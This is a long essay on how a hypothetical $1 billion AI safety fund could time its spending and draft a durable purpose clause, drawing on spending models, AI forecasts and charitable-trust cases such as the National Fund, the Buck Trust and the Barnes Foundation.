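The most serious objection to waiting is the risk that the fund loses its purpose. A 2% yearly chance of that would cancel the 2% gap, so the fund would gain nothing from other people's impatience. Trammell guessed a loss rate of 0.5% a year from what he called a cursory look at long-lasting institutions with fairly clear values. He left out family trusts, which had done badly. The wider record suggests planning for 1% to 2%, which leaves little or no gain. Trammell's defence is that the true rate is uncertain and might be low, in which case the rewards of waiting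 are huge. This makes sense for someone who is giving away one of many fortunes and can accept a small chance of a large gain, but it is less attractive to a founder who has only one fortune.

Trammell made an exception for AI. He said donors who expect transformative AI (AI that reshapes society) within about a decade should spend a lot now, because AI might cause a catastrophe or make everyone so rich that charity becomes pointless. If they expect it later, he said, the right choice is unclear, partly because AI might make money more useful or help institutions stay faithful to their purposes. He saw about a one in three chance that he would later wish he had recommended less saving.

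### A test for the example fund

One way to decide whether to wait is to compare yearly rates. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post about giving to the global poor, makes the simplest version of this comparison. World shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years, while the income at the 10th percentile worldwide has grown by 2.62% a year, so money invested in shares grows faster than the incomes of the people it is meant for. A commenter added that the loss rate should be subtracted from the return. The case for waiting is weaker with a steeper curve for diminishing returns, which the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses. The cost of helping then rises by 4.2% a year instead of 2.62%, and a loss rate of 1% cancels the gain.

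AI safety needs one more term, for the chance that the money comes too late. Suppose that a dollar spent today buys one unit of results. If the trustees keep the dollar for a year instead:

- it grows by the real return, r;
- the trustees get better at choosing grants, so it buys k more;
- there is a chance h that the fund loses the dollar or its purpose;
- each result costs c more;
- there is a chance p that the decisive period for AI has passed, and then the dollar buys nothing.

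Multiplying these together, the kept dollar is expected to buy about e^(r + k − h − c − p) units. Waiting wins if that is more than one:

r + k > h + c + p

We calculate p from a forecast in the same way that we calculate the loss rate from a survival record. If the decisive period has a 50% chance of passing within 10 years, p is 0.693 / 10, or 6.9% a year. If it has a 50% chance of passing within 40 years, p is 1.7% a year. For the example fund, we assume a 5% return on diversified investments, a loss rate of 1.5% and costs that rise by 2% a year, roughly in line with skilled wages. The 2% for learning is a guess.

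| Yearly rate | Half chance within 10 years | Half chance within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Real return (r) | +5.0% | +5.0% |
| Better choice of grants (k) | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| Loss rate (h) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Rising cost of results (c) | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Decisive period has passed (p) | −6.9% | −1.7% |
| Net gain from waiting | −3.4% | +1.8% |
| Value of $1 after ten years, compared with $1 spent now | $0.71 | $1.19 |

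With these numbers, the two sides balance when the 50% probability point is about 20 years away. Without any gain from learning, they balance at 46 years.

The cost term c could easily be much higher than 2%, because it depends on how much other donors spend. If each doubling of spending on AI safety adds the same amount of good, the last dollar does half as much good each time the total doubles. The field's spending roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. If it only doubled over the next ten years, that would add almost 7 percentage points a year to c, and spending now would be better even with the 40-year forecast. The field would also find more researchers and projects, which would offset some of this. A crash in AI shares could also cut total spending and make every saved dollar more valuable.

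The return is also less certain than it looks. The 5% figure is based on the trustees having already sold the AI shares and the cryptocurrency. Trammell adds that if most investors expected a catastrophe, they would demand higher returns, which would offset part of p. A founder who expects transformative AI sooner than most investors do can't rely on those higher returns.

The test gives almost no guidance to a founder who thinks the two forecasts equally likely, because a dollar kept for ten years is then worth $0.95 on average and a dollar kept for thirty years is worth $1.03. These values are higher than averaging the two rates would give, because the 40-year case counts for more the longer the money is kept.

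Trammell has a rule for how much donors should spend in a year, rather than whether one more dollar should wait. It assumes that the time is ordinary and that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Donors to a cause should then spend a share of their money equal to h + p each year. Returns don't affect this share, because a high return makes saving more productive but also makes later years richer, so extra money does less good then. The example fund would spend 8.4% a year with the 10-year forecast, 3.2% with the 40-year one, and about 4.7% at first if it gave them even odds. Trammell meant the rule for all donors to a cause together. A fund that spends $50 million in a field that spends $1.85 billion barely changes the total, so the all-or-nothing answer from the test suits it better.

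### A model from 2022

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to work out how fast AI safety funders should spend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) It models a single funder who controls all the money for the field, which it puts at $4 billion, and searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well.

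The funder can buy research, meaning technical knowledge and skilled people, or influence over the companies that develop AI. In the equations below, M is money, R is research, I is influence, and a and b are the yearly spending on each:

dM/dt = rM − a − b

dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = b^0.2 × I^0.3 × q − 0.25I

The small exponents mean that returns diminish steeply. Doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research in a year. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence has a half-life of under three years and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it (q falls over time). Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

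Research and influence combine into "preparedness". The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparedness achieves almost nothing, a middling amount helps a lot and further gains then level off. The model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, and takes off 2% a year for other disasters. Its recommended spending for 2022 to 2030, as a yearly share of the funder's money, was roughly:

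| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Half chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. In the medium-difficulty case with AGI by 2030, the best schedule did 39% better than spending 4% every year, but in the hard case with AGI by 2050 it did less than 2% better. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, because the funder has to quickly reach the level of spending where extra money helps most. If AGI is far off, a harder problem calls for saving until there is enough money to reach that level.

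The model's weak point is its inputs. There are about 40, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model also leaves out safety research that other people fund, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. A funder whose money grows by 20% a year can spend 12% of it and still get richer, so the table doesn't apply to a fund that earns 5%. When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were spending.

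Their estimate of the available money also soon proved wrong. They started from $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Selling Bankman-Fried's assets earlier would have been more useful than any schedule for spending them.

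In an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with early AGI. Cook later ran a version of the 2022 model that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for simple schedules that did well across them. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. The best schedule with one change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are more useful to a founder than the 35%, because they don't depend on one guess about when AGI arrives.

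### How forecasts have moved

Cook and Corlouer treated a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 as the short-timelines case. At the time, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks behind METR's original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that fast-improving models called for longer ones. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, calculated that growth had sped up to about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

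Progress hadn't slowed by November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, so the results are clearer evidence that AI research is speeding up than of when the decisive period will come.

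People who read the same evidence still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term" because AI companies were training models on one skill at a time, which would make little sense if a system that learned like a person were close. On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

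The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated the question on Patel's podcast two weeks later, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert, at about 20% before 2029. His forecast has changed too. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu said they expected AGI to take another three decades.

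Both forecasts give the same result on this test. Erdil's median is 14 years away, which makes p about 5% a year. If Patel's 2030 is treated as a 50% chance, p is about 17%. Both are above the 3.5% at which waiting breaks even. The forecast of a 50% chance within 40 years is now much more cautious than the sceptic's in this debate.

Money may still be useful after AI matches human experts, though. The decisive period could start then and last for years, and if AI systems can do good safety research themselves, a fund could buy a great deal of it quickly. This is the best reason to keep some money back, even for a founder who agrees with Patel.

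### Closing dates that other donors chose

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, disliked perpetual endowments and thought a time limit would save trustees from bureaucracy and routine. In 1928 he told the trustees of the Rosenwald Fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years early. By then it had helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South. Most of the fund's wealth was in Sears shares, which lost most of their value after 1929, a problem the example fund's founder would recognise.

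Charles Feeney, co-founder of Duty Free Shoppers, wanted to give away his money while he was alive. His foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, decided in the early 2000s to spend everything. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. Over $600 million of its last grants paid for fellowship programmes meant to run for around two decades. A foundation that closes this way transfers part of the risk of mission drift to the organisations it funds.

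Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. The foundation had originally planned to close some decades after its founders died. Gates wanted to speed up work on problems such as polio and malaria, which more money now could help end sooner.

None of these donors faced a deadline like the one AI may create. If there is a 50% chance that the decisive period will end within 10 years, there is only about a 27% chance that it will still be open at the end of 2045. A closing date in the mid-2030s makes more sense for an AI safety fund, and it lets the fund spend more each year. At a 5% real return, $1 billion pays for $50 million a year forever, $80 million a year for 20 years, or $130 million a year for 10 years.

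### Schedules that don't bet on one forecast

The simplest option is the schedule from Cook's random trials, which spends about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% after that. For a $1 billion fund, this means roughly $80 million in the first year. The schedule doesn't require judging when the decisive period will come. If it comes late, the fund will still have most of its money, but if it comes early, most of the money will be spent too late to matter.

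A founder who takes the late-2026 forecasts seriously would do better to spend most of the fund over ten years and hold back a reserve. The example fund could spend its shares and cryptocurrency over the ten years and keep its $200 million in cash as the reserve. At quoted prices, the shares and cryptocurrency are worth $800 million and would pay for about $104 million of grants a year. If the shares fell by 80% and the cryptocurrency sold for half its price, they would pay for $28.5 million a year. The reserve has to stay out of AI shares because a crash in those shares is one of the times the field would need it most. The founder should expect to spend less than $104 million in the first year or two, while the trustees hire people who can judge grants.

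The trustees could release the reserve when one of these events happened:

- AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI company without human direction.
- A major government sets a date for deciding on binding rules for advanced AI.
- Total funding for AI safety falls by half within a year.

Cook and Corlouer modelled something similar, a "fire alarm". In their model, being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months before AGI raised the value of the outcome by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in the last year raised it by 56%. They assumed little of the money would be usable because of slow transactions, assets that are hard to sell and doubts about whether the alarm was real. They also expected money to buy very little research at that stage, because only a few people inside the AI companies would have the access to do it. So trustees should agree in advance which organisations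 would get the reserve and how much each could use.

The ten-year plan could spend the money too early if AI takes much longer than expected. Under the 40-year forecast, there is an 84% chance that the decisive period will not have ended when the main fund runs out in 2036. The example fund would then depend on newer donors to continue its work. That is a reasonable bet given how much people with AI wealth have promised to give away, but those donors may not come through. The founder can reduce this risk by choosing grants that would be useful on either timetable. Forethought notes that work aimed at the next few years also builds a community of researchers, who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

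The reserve also needs a final date, perhaps 2041, after which the trustees must spend whatever is left. Without one, trustees who never agree that a triggering event has happened could keep $200 million invested forever. METR warned in its November report that AI abilities are getting harder to measure, so a trigger tied to a score on one test could be meaningless within a couple of years. A trigger described in plain words will last longer, if the documents also name who decides whether it has been met.

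## Writing the purpose and the rules for changing it

A purpose clause is the sentence in a fund's founding document that defines what the trustees may spend the money on. Trustees who follow it are usually safe from legal challenge even if their grants do no good, but they usually need a court's permission to abandon it. So the founder of the example fund needs wording in 2026 that will still make sense in 2036 and that trustees can't stretch to cover whatever they like.

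### Narrow purposes and broad ones

La Verne Noyes, a Chicago windmill manufacturer, left $3.5 million in 1919 to fund college scholarships for soldiers of the First World War and their descendants. The selectors could not consider race, sex, politics or religion, which was unusually open for the time. Adam (2026), in *Foundations can outlive their charitable missions*, points out that more than a quarter of Americans now have no ancestors who lived in the country before 1945, so the scholarships mainly help white Christian students. The colleges that hold the money can't change the ancestry requirement, because plenty of eligible students still apply.

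The chocolate maker Milton Hershey founded a boarding school for orphans in 1909, and it now has more money than it can spend on that purpose. Its endowment had passed $23 billion by 2024. The school spends roughly $190 million a year, or about $90,000 per pupil for 2,100 pupils, and still runs a surplus of more than $850 million. It got permission to put $50 million into a medical school in 1963, but was refused permission in 1999 to spend $25 million on training teachers for at-risk children.

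A fund with a narrow purpose can start with too little money to carry it out and later have more than it can use. Joseph How, a sea captain from Maine, left an estate of about $1,500 in 1870 to found a home for poor sailors. According to a judgment reprinted in CALI's legal casebook *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, How's heirs argued in 1912 that this was too little to do anything with. By the 1950s, a forgotten investment in a Chicago leather company had increased the estate's value to more than $300,000, and the trustee was asking the court how to dispose of the income.

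Broad purposes avoid these problems by permitting almost anything. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is about as broad as the purpose Rockefeller gave his foundation.

Some generous purposes aren't legally charitable. Charles Walker left land to start a fund that would grow at 6% for about 346 years, until it could give every adult American a million dollars. A Texas appeals court ruled that this was not a charity, because making individuals richer regardless of need doesn't promote the interests of the community as a whole. A final clause that shares whatever is left among everyone would face the same problem.

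### Three clauses and four futures

Here are three possible clauses for the example fund.

- Narrow: "The trustees shall use the fund for research into detecting and preventing deception by large language models."
- Broad: "The trustees shall use the fund to help advanced AI benefit humanity."
- Ranked: "The trustees shall use the fund to reduce the risk that AI systems, or people using them, kill more than a million people or permanently take control of society out of human hands. If that risk becomes negligible, or more money can no longer reduce it, they shall use the fund to reduce the risk of other catastrophes on that scale. If that too becomes impossible, they shall give everything within three years to charities that save lives in the poorest countries."

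| Future | Narrow | Broad | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers solve the technical problem | Trustees go on funding research nobody needs | Trustees pick a new subject | Work on misuse and policy continues, then other catastrophes |
| Governments take over the work | Grants duplicate public research | Trustees pick a new subject | Trustees fund what governments neglect, including scrutiny of governments |
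| "AI safety" comes to mean something else | No effect | Trustees can follow the new meaning | No effect |
| A new kind of AI replaces today's | Trustees fund work on obsolete systems or go to court | No effect | No effect |

The narrow clause does badly in three of the four futures, and worst when a new kind of AI arrives, which is quite likely within ten years. A court might not agree to change the clause then, because people could still study old language models, just as there are still students descended from soldiers of 1918. The clause holds up well if the meaning of "AI safety" changes, because it names a specific danger instead of using the phrase.

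Under the broad clause, the trustees will always have something to fund, but they can also drop catastrophic risk whenever they like, as they could if they were told to "help AI go well". If "AI safety" came to mean keeping chatbots polite, or building the most powerful systems before a rival country does, the clause would let them fund that too.

The ranked clause names harms, not methods, so the trustees can adapt to new technology without amending it. Its weak point is the decision to move from one rank to the next. Trustees who have lost interest in AI could declare the risk negligible, while trustees who have built careers on it might never do so. AI companies would benefit from a declaration that the risk is negligible. The threshold of a million deaths also excludes fraud, job losses and most accidents, so a founder who cares about those needs a lower threshold.

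According to the law review article *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, a donor can name alternative purposes in the gift itself; otherwise, the charity may have to ask a court to change the purpose.

### Cy-près and Britain's National Fund

*Beyond Donor Intent* lists three things that a trustee in the United States traditionally has to prove for a court to redirect a gift under cy-près: the purpose has become impossible or impracticable, the trust serves a real charitable purpose, and the donor had a general charitable intent. General intent means that the donor would rather see the money go to a related cause than have the trust end. Without it, the money goes back to the donor or, more often, the donor's estate. The state attorney general or another interested party can also ask for the change.

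Many states have adopted a model law, the Uniform Trust Code, which adds "wasteful" to the grounds for changing a charitable trust's purpose and presumes that the donor had a general charitable intent. The example fund's founder can settle the matter by declaring that intent in one sentence, so that no distant heir has a reason to sue.

English judges used to apply cy-près strictly. In 1873 one refused to let money meant for freeing imprisoned debtors pay for a school for convicts' children. In 1881 the appeal judges were more flexible about a 1643 gift that paid £10 a year to the poor and to apprentices in Kensington. Kensington had grown from a village into a wealthy suburb and the income had risen to more than £2,000, so the judges accepted a scheme that also paid for hospitals, evening classes and scholarships. Parliament widened the doctrine in 1960 and again in 2006.

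Under the Charities Act 2011, a court in England now changes a charity's purpose in two steps. It first checks that the original purpose has failed in one of the ways the Act lists, for instance because trustees can no longer carry it out, somebody else already provides for it adequately, or it has stopped being a "suitable and effective" use of the money. The court then chooses a new purpose by weighing the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether the new purpose is suitable and effective today.

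Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner of the bank Barings, set up the National Fund anonymously in January 1928 with £500,000. The trustees were to reinvest all the income until the fund could pay off Britain's entire national debt, alone or with other money. Farrer hoped that other rich people would add to the fund when they saw it growing. Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935, left it more than £400,000, but gifts had dried up by the mid-1980s.

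The investments did well, and the fund was worth about £600 million by the time of the judgment by Zacaroli (2022) in *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*. But the debt had grown from £7.6 billion to £2,278 billion. The fund's share of it had risen only from 0.007% to 0.026%, and at that pace the fund would have taken nearly 600 more years to match the debt. Zacaroli had already ruled in 2020 that the original purpose had failed, since the money would otherwise be held indefinitely without helping anyone.

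The Attorney General, who supervises charities in England, wanted to put the whole fund towards the debt at once. The trustee wanted to turn it into a general grant-making charity. An economist calculated that putting the fund towards the debt would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to raise spending on each primary school pupil by £1.19. The trustee's lawyer called the payment "a futile, symbolic gesture".

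Zacaroli still chose reducing the national debt because it fit the spirit of the gift and was closer to its original purposes. He did not think the greater usefulness of a grant-making charity outweighed these reasons. The Court of Appeal agreed. Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, explained that the judges had to find an appropriate purpose for this particular gift, not the best use of £600 million. Farrer had let the trustees use part of the fund to reduce the debt in a national emergency. Reducing the debt was still possible, so Lewison saw no reason to look further.

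The National Debt Commissioners cancelled the bonds this year. Proto Thema's *Britain* (2026) reported a January announcement that £607 million of them would be cancelled, out of a debt approaching £3 trillion. The Commissioners for the Reduction of the National Debt's *CRND receipts and payments accounts* (2026) show £620 million of bonds bought and then cancelled in the year to March. Nearly a century of compound growth therefore reduced the debt by about 0.02%.

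Farrer's side provision for emergencies ended up deciding where all the money went. This suggests that judges will take a donor's own second choice seriously, which supports using the ranked clause but is also a reason to write the second choice carefully.

### The Buck Trust and the variance power

Beryl Buck, who lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate for the needy and for other charitable purposes in the county. The San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants in five Bay Area counties, was to distribute the money. The main asset was a block of Belridge Oil shares, which the tax authorities valued at about $170 each. In 1979 Shell bought them for $3,665 each, a total of $253 million. Marin was by then the second-wealthiest county in the country.

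The San Francisco Foundation is a community foundation, a charity that pools gifts from many donors for the benefit of one area. Such foundations usually keep a variance power, which lets their boards redirect a gift without going to court. Frederick Goff, a Cleveland lawyer, promoted the idea because he worried about donors binding later generations. Under federal tax rules, the power should cover restrictions that have become unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or out of line with the community's needs.

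The San Francisco Foundation's rules required a unanimous vote to spend any of the Buck money outside Marin. In January 1984 four committee members voted to do so, two voted against and one abstained. The majority then asked a court to allow it under cy-près.

*The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987) shows in detail how weak the foundation's case was. The foundation argued only that the money would do more good in poorer counties, not that Marin's needs had been met. A year earlier its director had written that worthwhile applications from Marin exceeded the trust's income. Early in the trial the judge, Homer Thompson, excluded evidence about needs elsewhere. The foundation's lawyers could still try to show that its grants in Marin had been inefficient, so they called its own staff to criticise grants the staff had earlier praised. Marin's charities were furious, and several became much keener to have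 the foundation removed.

In July 1986 the foundation gave up and resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust* reported that a new foundation based in Marin would take over. Thompson still had to rule on the petition because some of its supporters had not settled. He refused it, finding that Buck's wishes were not illegal, impossible or impracticable to carry out, and that she had wanted the money to stay in Marin whatever it was worth. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

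Nobody appealed, so the case set no precedent on how broadly courts can read "impracticable". Dale thinks the foundation could realistically have won only by persuading a higher court to widen the doctrine. The trial judgment is still a fair guide to what trustees can expect if they argue only that the money could do more good elsewhere.

Buck's lawyer, John Elliott Cook, testified that he had never heard of the variance power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. A founder who gives through a community foundation should read its variance rules before signing. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* reports that its committee now adheres strictly to donor intent.

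A 21-fold rise like Belridge's would turn the example fund's $600 million of shares into about $13 billion, though such growth is much less likely for a company that is already large. Dale suggests that a donor who wants a restriction to survive a windfall should say so in writing. The fund's document could state that the purpose applies whatever the fund is worth, or that anything above, say, $5 billion goes to the second rank.

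### Deviation and the Barnes Foundation

The doctrine of deviation lets a court change an administrative term, such as the number of trustees, without changing the purpose. In the Barnes case, the judge asked whether the term was administrative, whether the donor could have foreseen the new circumstances, and whether the change was necessary to prevent serious harm to the charity's purpose.

Albert Barnes collected paintings by Cézanne, Seurat and Soutine and displayed them in a gallery in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, that was also a school of art appreciation. His trust document required the paintings to stay there. By 2002 his foundation was in serious financial trouble, and three other foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, offered to help it raise $150 million if the collection moved to the centre of Philadelphia and the board grew from five trustees to fifteen.

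Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* follows the case through both rulings. In January 2004, Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board but called the move "far more complex". He wanted clear proof that it was necessary and that no smaller change would do. He told the foundation to find out whether it could raise $50 million by selling land or art not hung in the gallery, and to produce a business plan for Philadelphia.

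After six days of hearings, Ott approved the move in December 2004. The foundation would recreate the old gallery inside a larger building and keep the Merion site for archives and research. He found that the plan was the "least drastic modification necessary to preserve the organization", although he doubted that the fundraising targets were realistic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that he thought the foundation needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke. The Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011) reported that he later refused to reopen the decision, when the new museum was already under construction.

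Goldman wanted the collection to move but thought Pennsylvania's courts were applying deviation far more loosely than the written law allowed. One reason for this looseness is that few people could oppose the trustees. A group of students tried, but Ott denied them full standing, the legal right to bring a case, so they could not appeal. A critic in Broad Street Review noted that state law makes the attorney general a party to every case about a charitable trust. But here the attorney general's office supported the trustees, and Ott rebuked its lawyer for cheerleading, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The man who said move* recounts.

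The Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion piece *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* sided with Ott, noting that nobody had proposed to change the purpose in Barnes's charter, which was to advance education and the appreciation of the fine arts. But Barnes seems to have cared at least as much about where the paintings hung and how they were arranged. The court could treat the location as administrative because the charter's statement of purpose left it out.

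A founder should therefore put anything essential in the purpose clause. If the example fund must never take money from AI companies, a line in the bylaws won't be enough. After a crash in AI shares, the trustees might be as short of money as the Barnes trustees were, and an AI company could offer to rescue the fund in return for board seats.

### The release rules in UPMIFA

The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA) is a 2006 model law that every US state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form. It covers endowments and other funds that charities hold themselves, but generally not trusts run by individuals or banks. It offers several ways to release a restriction, and the easiest is to get a living donor's written consent.

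The Act also lets a court lift a restriction on how a charity invests a gift if the restriction has become impracticable or wasteful, or gets in the way of managing the money. If a founder forbade the trustees to sell the AI shares, a court could lift the ban, but perhaps only after the shares had lost most of their value.

| Route | What can change | Test | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks or amendment clause | Whatever the document allows | Whatever the document sets | Whoever the document names |
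| Cy-près in the US | Purpose | Impossible, impracticable or illegal (in many states also wasteful), with general charitable intent | A court, with the attorney general able to take part |
| Cy-près in England | Purpose | Purpose has failed; new one chosen by spirit, closeness and usefulness | A court or the Charity Commission |
| Deviation | Administrative terms | Unforeseen circumstances, and serious harm to the purpose without a change | A court, with the attorney general able to take part |
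| Variance power | Restrictions on a gift to a community foundation | Restriction is unnecessary, impossible or out of line with local needs | The foundation's board, sometimes unanimously |
| UPMIFA, living donor | Any restriction | New use must be one of the charity's own charitable purposes | The donor and the charity |
| UPMIFA, court | Purpose or use | Unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful | A court, after notice to the attorney general |
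| UPMIFA, small old fund | Any restriction | Same grounds, with the fund under $25,000 and over 20 years old | The charity alone, 60 days after telling the attorney general |

Some states have raised the $25,000 limit, but by far too little to matter to a billion-dollar fund. The living donor's consent could matter a great deal. It gives the example fund an easy way to correct mistakes while the founder is alive, but it also gives the trustees a reason to lobby an ageing founder.

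### A charity that reached its goal

The March of Dimes is one of the few charities that finished what they set out to do. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and for the 1954 field trial of about 1.8 million children. The government licensed the vaccine in April 1955.

The foundation then had staff, local chapters and many volunteers, but its target disease was disappearing. In 1958 its leaders announced that it would turn to birth defects, and it later took on premature birth as well. It still works on both. This was adaptation rather than drift, even if a cynic could call it an organisation looking for a reason to exist, because the leaders chose the new goal openly and the old one was close to achieved.

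The March of Dimes also raised most of its money year by year, so donors who disliked the new cause could stop giving. The example fund would lack this safeguard, because its trustees would already hold $1 billion and could change course without losing funding. Success in AI safety would also be harder to recognise than success against polio, where doctors could count the cases.

### Whether the dead should decide

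In 1789, the year Franklin added his two trusts to his will, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something without owning it. Lechterman (2023) draws two objections to long-lived charity from the letter in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*. The first is that the dead have no natural right to control property, so a law that lets them do it needs some other justification. The second is that each generation should run its own affairs, much as each nation does, so a dead donor's instructions look a little like foreign rule.

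Lechterman adds that people put up with their neighbours' misguided charities partly because their neighbours put up with theirs. A donor who died in 1928 never has to put up with the choices people make in 2026, so this reciprocity doesn't exist between generations.

Lechterman does not want to abolish perpetual charities, but he thinks control by the dead is wrong to the extent that they could not judge the conditions in which their money would be used. He thinks the law should stop them from binding later people on the basis of beliefs that have proved false. The ranked clause fits this view quite well, because the founder's opinions about which research methods matter will probably look mistaken by 2036, while the founder's belief that a million deaths would be terrible will not.

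Defenders of donor intent reply that people will give less if they expect others to override their terms, which Moody and Peng list among the main arguments on that side. English judges take this concern seriously too. Lewison quoted an earlier judgment that warned against discouraging donors by "a too ready use" of cy-près, but that judgment also recognised that unforeseen events can stop a gift from doing what the donor hoped.

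There is little evidence that looser rules put donors off. Dale knew of no data on the question and suggested checking whether British giving fell after Parliament widened cy-près in 1960. Adam cites a survey of 85 wealthy donors from the late 1960s, when some members of Congress wanted to make foundations close after 40 years. The donors said they would be much less willing to create foundations under such a rule. But the survey asked about forced closure, not changed terms, and the donors had reason to exaggerate.

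A better reply is that loosening a donor's terms gives control of the money to a few unelected trustees, not to the living in general. Jefferson's argument supports taxing large estates, or giving the public a say in what foundations do, more than it supports letting seven people rewrite a purpose in private. That is a good reason for the example fund to make any change slow and public.

### An amendment clause for the example fund

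Suppose the example fund has seven trustees. The founder also names a protector, an outside person or organisation whose only job is to guard the purpose. The clause could run as follows:

- Any two trustees, or the protector, may propose moving to the next rank or rewording the purpose.
- The proposer must set out in writing which condition has been met. The trustees then pay for two outside reports, one of which must argue against the change. Nobody with a financial stake in an AI company, or in the proposed new cause, may write a report or vote.
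- The trustees publish the proposal and the reports, and tell the state attorney general.
- Five of the seven trustees must vote for the change, wait twelve months, and vote for it again by the same margin. The fund makes no grants for the new purpose in the meantime.
- The protector may veto any change. So may the founder, for the first ten years.
- Changes to this clause must follow the same steps.

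To see the reason for five votes, suppose each trustee independently backs a good change 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. The binomial formula then gives the chance that a proposal passes a single vote.

| Votes needed out of seven | Good change passes | Bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 13% |
| 5 | 85% | 3% |
| 6 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.02% |

Requiring unanimity, as San Francisco does, would block about four in five good changes. Real trustees talk to each other and tend to share opinions, so bad changes would probably pass more often than the table shows. The second vote, the hostile report and the veto are meant to guard against this.

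The 1984 vote in San Francisco, with four in favour, would have failed under a five-vote rule too, but the majority would still have wanted to go to court. The example fund's document should therefore bar the trustees from spending the fund's money on a petition for a change that has failed under this clause, unless the protector agrees. A lawyer would have to check how far a court would honour this bar, since trustees may have a duty to seek the court's help when a purpose has truly failed.

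The twelve-month delay applies only when the trustees want to leave AI risk altogether or rewrite the purpose. A new kind of AI system won't trigger the clause, because the first rank doesn't mention methods. A year is a long time to lose in AI if the trustees turn out to be right, but they can hold back most of the $104 million of planned grants during the wait, which may save all the fund's remaining money if they turn out to be wrong.

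Decisions to release the $200 million reserve should not go through this procedure and should need only four votes out of seven. They change when the fund spends its money, not what it spends it on, and the fund would have less than a year to respond to a crash in funding or a government deadline.

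## Choosing the legal form and making the gift binding

The example fund's purpose clause and voting rules bind only the people who own its money, so the founder has to decide who will own it. A court can enforce a protector's veto in a charitable trust, but in a donor-advised fund the veto would be only a request, which the sponsoring charity could ignore.

### Six legal forms

"Trust" and "corporation" are forms under state law, while "private foundation" is a federal tax status that either can have. A grantmaking trust or corporation funded by one family's gift almost always has that status. The table gives the US rules, with deduction limits as percentages of the donor's income for the year. Donors can carry unused deductions forward for five years.

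| Form | Who owns the money | Who can change the purpose | Required payout | Tax treatment | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | The trustees | A court, or whoever the trust document names | 5% a year if it is a private foundation | Depends on its tax status | State attorney general, courts, tax authority |
| Nonprofit corporation | The corporation | Its directors, sometimes with members' consent | 5% a year if it is a private foundation | Depends on its tax status | State attorney general, tax authority |
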